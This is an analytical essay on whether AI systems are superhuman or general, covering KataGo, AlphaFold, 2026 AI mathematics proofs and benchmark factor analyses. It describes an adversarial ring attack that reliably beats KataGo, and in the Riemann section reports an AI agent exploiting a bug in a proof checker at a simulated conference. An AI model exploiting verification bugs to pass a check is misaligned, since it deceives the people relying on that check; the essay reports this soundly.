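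Over nine rounds, each new version of the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and a new adversary then learned to beat that version. By the end, the program could defeat the first eight adversaries but not the ninth. To a human player, the various rings of stones look much alike and are about equally easy to deal with. The program seems to have learned to handle each one separately, without learning that any ring can be captured like any other group.

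Some people had blamed the design of KataGo's network, which processes the board in small patches and might fail to track a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never need to build or attack such rings.

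The defenses made attacks take more compute, and the separate new adversary almost never won once the defended program could examine 4,096 positions. Training on enough attacks may make a Go program secure. But none of the three defenses was enough, even though Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go as an easy case for defense, since an attacker has few legal moves to choose from and the program was already far above human strength.

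In ordinary play, by contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported that he had five hours per game plus extra time for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and was not allowed to calculate during his turns. Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reported that he won the third by 11.5 points by avoiding fights and concentrating on territory.

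Three games are too few to measure KataGo's lead precisely, but they suggest a lead of about two stones over the best human under those time limits. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, could give a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap and still win. The two results come from different versions and conditions, but they differ too much for a single rating of playing strength to describe both.

Whether KataGo is superhuman therefore depends on the task. It is superhuman against people who try to win in the usual ways, but it was not superhuman against opponents free to use any legal strategy, since people who knew the ring attack beat it reliably. On a strict reading, these programs would miss the Superhuman level in Google DeepMind's grid. That reading may be too harsh, because no human found the attack in the years when KataGo was in wide use, and it took a specially trained AI to reveal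 it. Once the attack was public, however, people could beat the program without an AI's help.

KataGo can fail this way and still be highly skilled elsewhere, as can image classifiers that make strange errors. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a dispute over altered pictures that look normal to people but cause classifiers to give wrong labels. One group of researchers called such classifiers a "Potemkin village", impressive only on ordinary pictures. Another found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. That defense doesn't work for KataGo, because a label is partly a human convention but the rules of Go settle whether a group has been captured, and KataGo was wrong. The failure mainly means that an average win rate doesn't measure how a system will do against someone looking for its weaknesses.

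### Moving the goalposts

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cautiously attributes to McCarthy the quip "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The complaint is that critics say a task requires intelligence and then, once a machine can do it, decide that it never did. This is compatible with what McCarthy wrote about racing fruit flies, because one can give a chess program full credit for its chess and still think it taught researchers little about intelligence.

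Hofstadter had said that a program would need general intelligence to become chess champion, and he gave up that claim after Deep Blue's victory. The alternative was to conclude that Deep Blue had general intelligence, so his change of mind was reasonable even though it looks like moving the goalposts. Rejecting that conclusion didn't depend on a critic's opinion, because the engineers knew exactly what the machine could do.

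A test can suddenly lose its value if specialized machines turn out to be good at it. Suppose someone in 1979 thought that one in ten of the machines engineers might build would have general intelligence, and that such a machine would have a 90% chance of becoming chess champion, while a specialized machine would have only a 5% chance. A win would then have raised the probability that the winner was general from 10% to 67%. If specialized machines turn out to have a 90% chance too, a win leaves the probability at 10%. The person hasn't changed their idea of intelligence, but has learned that chess is easier for specialized machines than they thought.

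The stronger reason to discount Deep Blue's success is that its approach did not extend even to Go. KQED gives a weaker reason, calling Deep Blue "less a marvel of Artificial Intelligence than of engineering" because it relied on the sheer number of positions it could examine. But a system that could use brute force to write novels and run companies as well as play chess would be general, however inelegant.

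AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue and worked out its own strategy, so people who had dismissed Deep Blue because of its brute force should have been more impressed by AlphaZero. If they dismissed AlphaZero too, they needed a different reason, and a good one was that each trained network could still play only one game. Someone who had objected to Deep Blue's narrowness from the start could consistently make the same objection to AlphaZero, but would also have to admit that the method had become much broader.

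If critics discount every milestone after the fact, their view can't be tested, and they dismiss real lessons along with exaggerated ones. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from chess, Go and other fields that general methods which make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Deep Blue fits this only partly, because its evaluation function was full of human expertise, but AlphaGo Zero fits it very well. Critics who dismiss the Go results as just another board game miss this lesson, which is the most useful thing about them.

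Hofstadter's prediction was wrong, but he said in advance what else a chess champion would be able to do, which most claims about milestones leave out. Anyone could therefore check whether chess was a good test by seeing whether the winning program could also discuss poetry.

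## Case histories from science: AlphaFold and AI mathematics

AI researchers cared about chess mainly as a stand-in for thinking. Biologists wanted to know the shapes of proteins, so AlphaFold's success would have mattered to them even if it had implied nothing about intelligence. Mathematicians likewise wanted the proofs that AI systems found in 2026. But those proofs came from language models of the kind that also write essays and code, so they are a different sort of evidence about general ability than AlphaFold's success.

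### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids whose shape largely determines what it does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years. AlphaFold's task is to work out the shape from the order alone. Trying every shape is hopeless because even if each of 100 links could take only three positions, there would be 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes.

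AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), relies on evidence from evolution. Suppose two amino acids far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that reverses one charge may ruin the protein unless a second mutation reverses the other charge. Across thousands of species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which suggests they are close in space.

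The program works in five steps:

1. It searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences in a table.
2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of positions. A chain of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs.
3. A neural network passes information back and forth between the tables 48 times. It considers positions in threes, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 units from B and B is 5 units from C, then A and C can't be 12 units apart.
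4. A second network turns the pair table into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, moves and rotates the pieces into place, and adds the remaining atoms.
5. The program feeds the result back in and repeats the process several times. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

DeepMind trained the networks on about 170,000 structures from a public database that laboratories had been filling since the 1970s. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when the program had fewer than about 30 related sequences to work with.

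### The CASP14 test

AlphaFold 2 demonstrated its accuracy at CASP, a protein structure prediction contest held every two years since 1994. The organizers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just measured, or are about to, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the measurements. No team can have trained on the answers, a guarantee that many benchmarks lack.

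The main score is the average of four percentages:

GDT = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

P<sub>1</sub> is the percentage of amino acids that are within 1 ångström of their measured positions after the assessors align the predicted and measured structures as closely as possible. The other three use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and neighboring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart.) If a prediction places 70% of the chain within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of it within 8, it scores 89.5.

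At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, regarded a score of about 90 as roughly comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, for which no similar structure was available as a guide, AlphaFold 2's median was 87.0. The first AlphaFold, which won in 2018, scored just under 60 on proteins of that kind. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next-best team.

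### Superhuman compared with whom?

Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold Superhuman because it outperforms the world's top scientists. It surely does, but the comparison is odd because CASP14 didn't test scientists working without software, and nobody can calculate the positions of thousands of atoms in their head. AlphaFold's rivals were other teams' programs, sometimes with expert adjustments. The closest thing to a human baseline comes from Foldit, an online game in which players pull model proteins into shape. In 2010 its players beat a leading program on several puzzles, but they too relied on software, which scored every shape they tried.

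"Superhuman" also doesn't describe how AlphaFold compares with laboratory measurement. CASP scores predictions against the measurements, so a perfect prediction can only match them. Where the two disagree, the prediction loses points even if the measurement is wrong. Some of AlphaFold's lowest scores were for structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method that often leaves more uncertainty than X-rays do. The biologist Andrei Lupas had spent a decade trying to interpret X-ray data on one protein when AlphaFold's prediction enabled his group to solve the structure in half an hour.

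AlphaFold's clear advantage over laboratory work is speed. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured.

### What AlphaFold left unsolved

"Solved" needs some qualification too. AlphaFold 2 gives one shape for each protein, but many proteins switch between several, and some stretches of chain have no fixed shape. It does not describe how the chain folds or reliably predict what a single mutation will do. It also initially predicted only single chains, although most proteins work with other molecules.

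DeepMind extended AlphaFold to groups of proteins with AlphaFold-Multimer (2021), then to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs with AlphaFold 3 (2024). To handle these new molecules, AlphaFold 3's developers replaced the part that moved rigid pieces into place with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step, much as image generators do. The change introduced a new weakness, as the program sometimes generates a plausible structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed structure.

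On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality, AlphaFold's extensions look like a move from one specific task to a family of closely related ones. AlphaZero's developers broadened a method in a similar way. But each extension of AlphaFold required new design work and a large supply of measured structures, and none brought the program any closer to choosing which protein to study or planning an experiment on it.

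### From specialized provers to language models

In mathematics, general systems overtook specialized ones within about a year. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for secondary-school students in which each problem is worth seven points. AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry, and AlphaProof worked on the rest, using a language model and a learning method based on AlphaZero's.

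AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, which dates from 2013, spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking that proofs otherwise need. Lean also made proving something like a game for AlphaProof, since it either accepts or rejects a proof.

The two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof. AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

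In July 2025, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limits. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Five students had perfect scores, so neither model was superhuman.

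Rapid progress in research mathematics soon followed. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, with answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI introduced it in late 2024, leading models solved less than 2%. On Tier 4, a later and harder set, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 97.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. Scores this high leave little room for the benchmark to distinguish future models.

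GPT-6 Astra has also contributed to work on an open problem in mathematics. For over a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

### The results of 2026

Five results from 2026 stand out:

| Problem | What the AI result established | System | How people checked it |
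|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | false | an internal OpenAI model | nine outside mathematicians verified the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture (by July) | false in three or more dimensions | Anthropic's Fable | direct calculation |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | false | OpenAI's AI and, separately, an internal Claude model | Lean, and simpler proofs by researchers |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory (October) | proved in four dimensions | OpenAI's AI | computer check, then a committee of five experts |
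| Riemann hypothesis (November) | proved | Claude, with Levent Alpöge | Lean and several independent proof checkers |

The first two are disproofs. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. OpenAI's model showed that the number can grow faster than that. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who said the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but did not think any human should get credit for the solution.

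The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map never locally squashes or folds space, another polynomial map can undo it. Refuting it requires a map that meets the condition but sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

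Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. OpenAI's proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. The outside committee accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof rests on.

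People closely guided the work on one of the remaining two results, while Anthropic reports no human input to the central idea of the other.

### A refutation without a guide

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies every condition. With 100 variables there are 2<sup>100</sup> assignments. Better methods can skip most of them, but the hypothesis held that the time needed in the worst case always grows at least as fast as 2<sup>cn</sup> for some fixed c above zero, so adding a fixed number of variables doubles the work, however large the puzzle already is.

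The new algorithms take time 2<sup>o(n)</sup>, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. They can still be far too slow in practice, and they leave the more famous question of P versus NP open. According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation of the hypothesis on October 26, with a proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which soon helped people understand why the hypothesis was false.

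AI work done without human guidance can still take a lot of computing, as OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations shows. According to the company's account, as summarized in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026), different groups of agents tried different versions of the problem, and OpenAI's coding system, Codex, passed findings between them. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It took 88 hours to propose a solution and another 17 to write and check it in Lean. If every agent ran throughout the first stage, that stage took about 100 years of combined running time.

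The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's work drew on private Codex sessions that he and Alpöge had about their unpublished research. The answer affects how to judge the milestone as well as who deserves credit, because "no human help" would be misleading if the central ideas came from people.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at one million cannot exceed about 550. For primes below x, this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of x.

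Anthropic reports that Claude's earlier attempt at the problem failed but produced a different result about the Riemann zeta function. In the successful attempt, Claude worked with Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic. According to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two techniques that had worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to a setting where they might work for the real problem. From there "Claude far outpaced me", he wrote. One of Claude's suggestions was to chain together a very large number of operations called theta lifts, about √X for a sum of length X.

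The timeline in Alpöge's letter runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a contrast that Quanta drew between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The most famous of these results is therefore better evidence of what a leading number theorist can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

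Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks:

1. The statement was the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiled without errors for dozens of people.
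3. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and not something easier under the same name.
4. Several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The fourth check addressed a recent worry. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people wondered whether an AI that couldn't find a proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, has not seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being told to. But an agent did exploit a bug in the proof checker at Paglieri and colleagues' simulated conference, so the precaution seems sensible.

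Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand the argument. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Lean also guarantees only the statement it is given. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In such a case, the theorem can be correct even if the written proof is wrong.

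### What exact checking makes possible

Comparison with a human mathematician's proof shows how much difference the checking made. Alpöge's seventeen million lines of Lean took about a day to confirm. On the day he released them, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres notes that Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

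Exact checking that takes little compute helps AI in two ways. During training, a program can attempt millions of problems and receive a reliable reward for each success, as in self-play at Go. After training, it can make many attempts at a new problem and keep one that passes the check.

Suppose a company has an AI model make 10,000 independent attempts at a problem, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. With a perfect checker, the company will almost certainly get a correct answer, and probably about ten. If the only check is instead an expert who approves 1% of wrong answers, the expert will approve about 100 wrong answers along with the ten right ones, so an approved answer has only about a 9% chance of being correct. The model is equally good in both cases, but in the second its work is close to useless without a better way to check it.

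AI's successes in mathematics, protein structure prediction, chess and Go all came in domains with a quick and reliable score. Lean can check proofs automatically, laboratories had spent half a century measuring protein structures that could serve as answers for AlphaFold, and the rules of chess and Go settle who won. Few fields have such a score. A doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment helped, and nobody can run a company 10,000 times and keep the best result.

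When AlphaFold 2 succeeded, there was no reason to expect the program to do anything else, whereas a language model that proves theorems can also explain them, write software and summarize a contract. But people already knew language models had this range. The proofs raised the models' level in mathematics and did not by themselves make them any broader. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had a near-perfect score on FrontierMath but scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks.

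AlphaProof was built for proofs, and a more general kind of system overtook it. This is at least evidence that high performance in mathematics doesn't require a narrow design, which people could reasonably have doubted when Deep Blue and AlphaFold were the main examples.

### Will progress in mathematics carry over?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in detail that AI's advance in mathematics will be repeated in AI development, though by an indirect route. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

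Patel concedes that AI has advanced furthest in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry." Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks it matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so inventing group theory was worth more than settling any long list of conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and don't much mind if nobody can explain why.

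The argument then extends beyond AI research. If AI becomes superhuman at improving learning methods, many fields should benefit, because these methods are general. Patel points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding. Both proved useful far more widely. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

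Patel does not think the theorems show that AI is already general. He calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He claims that a later stage is near even though current systems are narrow, much as a seed AI could be good at AI programming before it was good at anything else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a similar conclusion from the Riemann proof in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. He also argues that AI's earlier successes might have come from solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that this explanation is harder to apply to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. This is a fair point about selection, but Alpöge guided the AI, so the proof is a less direct test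 of AI than those people may have had in mind.

The main doubt is whether AI research is as checkable as Patel's argument requires. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that someone must define a measure of progress before an AI can improve on it, and that turning a vague goal into a measure nobody can game is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He regards the second as a key difference between people and current AI.

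That answers part of the objection, but cost is also a problem. If testing a research idea takes a $100,000 training run, trying 10,000 ideas, as one might try 10,000 ways to prove a theorem, would cost a billion dollars. Researchers can test ideas on small models first, but some improvements disappear at larger scale. Checking the most valuable ideas can also be very slow. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

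Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast, is more cautious about timing. His median date for full automation is 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra provide some mixed evidence on whether gains in mathematics carry over to science. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 14.6 percentage points higher on FrontierMath Tier 4. On Terminal-Bench Science the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, but on LifeSciBench, a life-science benchmark, it rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%. A comparison of two models can't establish a pattern, and developers may have trained the newer one harder for some tests than for others.

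## Broad test batteries and the correlations between scores

Two models are too few to tell whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields, but researchers now have scores for hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks. If the models that are best at mathematics also tend to be best at law, reading and programming, a common ability like Spearman's g-factor might underlie these skills.

### What a general factor is

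A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they move exactly in step, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different kinds of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. When every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

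Researchers often measure how much the tests have in common by computing the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across test-takers. Its share of the total variance indicates how well a single number could summarize the whole battery.

The arithmetic is easy for four tests that all correlate equally. Suppose researchers rescale each test so that its variance is 1, which makes the total variance 4, and call the correlation between any two tests r. The component gives every test a weight of ½, because the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. Its variance is then a quarter of 4 + 12r, where the 4 comes from the tests themselves and the 12r from the six pairs, each counted twice. Dividing by the total variance gives:

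share = (1 + 3r) / 4

If the tests are unrelated, the share is 25%, the same as each test contributes. It rises to 57% if r is 0.43, and to 92.5% if r is 0.90.

For k tests the share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k, which falls as k grows. With correlations of 0.5, it is 62.5% for four tests but 51% for 39. The same correlations therefore look stronger in a short battery than in a long one.

### A summary or a cause?

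Several mechanisms could produce a large first component. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would cause it. The pattern is very robust in people. General factors from test batteries that different psychologists assembled independently correlate above 0.95, and g predicts job performance and educational attainment.

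In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 70 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 49 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. With four such tests, the first component accounts for about 78% of the variance, even though this mind has no general ability. Improving a few of its skills would raise its scores on most of the tests, but wouldn't help on a new test that used none of those skills.

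Later psychologists suggested another possible explanation, that separate abilities help each other develop. For example, a child who reads well can learn more mathematics from a textbook, so the two skills become correlated even if they were unrelated at first.

### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in 3,862 language models listed on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were near copies, so they removed similar models, which left 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% typically found in people.

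Part of that difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 or more questions, and models don't get tired, so chance affected their scores less than it affects people's. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63.

The battery was also narrow. It had no tests of spatial ability, memory span or speed, and nine of its 12 tests came from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. The three tests of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were practically the same test for ranking models, even though one covered law and ethics and another covered health.

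Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, matching the four kinds of test. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. They left open whether the general factor in models is intelligence or achievement, meaning accumulated learning. A student who has memorized every past exam paper might get the same mark as one who can solve unfamiliar problems.

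The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single general factor with the three factors found in an earlier study led by Ryan Burnell: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models, warns that aggregate leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise. A slightly higher rank may therefore not reflect greater ability.

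### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer asked whether the factor has changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but fewer than half of the possible scores were available. Among the 19 models with results on all five of his core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

He then split the models by release date and looked at four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics and programming. The last column below applies the formula for equally correlated tests to his average correlations:

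| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Share if all pairs correlated equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 92.5% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 57% |

In the last period, the actual share is higher than the formula gives because the correlations were uneven, with scores on some tests still closely correlated.

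Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 AI companies were all training ever larger models on more text, so the models' abilities rose together. Later the companies began to specialize. From September 2024, for instance, some released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and do especially well at hard mathematics and science.

The fall to 64% is based on only four models, too few for Krakauer's significance test. Where he had enough models, the test found exactly one significant factor every time. His better evidence for a decline comes from the five-benchmark battery, where the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each.

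Even that decline might not be due to specialization. Krakauer argues that each period is too short for release dates to matter much, but the second lasted about 13 months and the third only six. Models released a year apart differ more in overall quality, which makes their scores on different tests look more closely related.

Saturation could also have weakened the correlations, because it leaves mostly chance differences between the leading models' scores. Suppose two abilities have a true correlation of 0.90. The observed correlation will be 0.87 if 97% of the variation in each test's scores reflects real differences in ability, but only 0.45 if half of it does.

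Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that the leftovers had an average correlation of −0.24, which he takes as a sign that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. But subtracting the component makes each model's leftovers roughly cancel out, so with five tests their average correlation will be about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs.

Among individual pairs, scores on contest mathematics and doctoral-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were scores on school arithmetic and programming (0.53), while scores on school arithmetic and doctoral-level science were negatively correlated (−0.80). With 19 models this is only suggestive, but the models' strengths don't seem to divide neatly by school subject, since the two mathematics tests ended up in different groups.

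### Why scores might rise together

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on which models are included. Release date is the most obvious reason for the correlation. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything, so benchmarks that test models from both years will rank them in much the same order.

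Krakauer corrected for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model's score was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive. Release date therefore explains some of the general factor, but apparently not most of it.

The correction doesn't remove other differences, such as size. Two models from the same month may have cost very different amounts to train, and the more expensive one will usually do better on all the tests. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values that training sets. Spending could raise scores on many tasks even if the tasks share no ability, just as a rich school may have both a better orchestra and a better football team even though practicing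 the violin doesn't improve anyone's football.

Language models also learn from much the same internet text, which covers both chemistry and law. A model that learns more from it will improve at both, whether or not knowing chemistry helps with legal questions. And companies know which benchmarks their customers will look at, so they can train for each one. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, recommends rephrasing test questions to catch models that have trained on very similar material.

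Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it raise performance on all of them at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

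The article uses a principal component analysis of Epoch AI's benchmark data. The first component accounts for about half of the variance, and its weights are all positive. The second is only borderline significant. It gives high weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognized that this combination describes Anthropic's Claude models, so the component is called "Claudiness".

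Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI counts as weak evidence for the contingent world. According to OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 has since scored 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the weakness in mathematics did not last. But the scores alone are not enough to tell whether coding skill eventually carried over to mathematics or Anthropic worked on mathematics separately.

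A benchmark for something unusual that models had never trained on could help tell the two worlds apart. If the scores still followed the general factor, that would support the deep world. The ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt at such a test. This kind of test is hard to carry out well, because outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, and because benchmarks get more attention if the best models fail at them.

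In the contingent world, models could still become very general, but someone would have to pay for every improvement. How soon models reached a later stage would depend on how long companies could keep finding money, training data and computing power.

### Stitching benchmarks together

If one number summarizes scores reasonably well, researchers can use it to compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to do this. They give each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that:

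score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

The formula gives an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

This invented example has two tests. Both have a slope of 2, and their difficulties are 1 and 2.5. Asterisks mark predictions for tests that a model did not take.

| Model | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
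|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.0 | 50% | 5%* |
| Middle | 2.0 | 88% | 27% |
| New | 2.5 | 95%* | 50% |
| Next | 3.0 | 98%* | 73% |

The old model took only the easy test and the new one only the hard test, but the middle model took both. Comparing its two scores shows how much harder the hard test is, which makes it possible to put all the models on one scale. The example also shows saturation on the easy test. Between the new model and the next one, the predicted score rises by 23 points on the hard test but only three on the easy one, although the gain in ability is the same.

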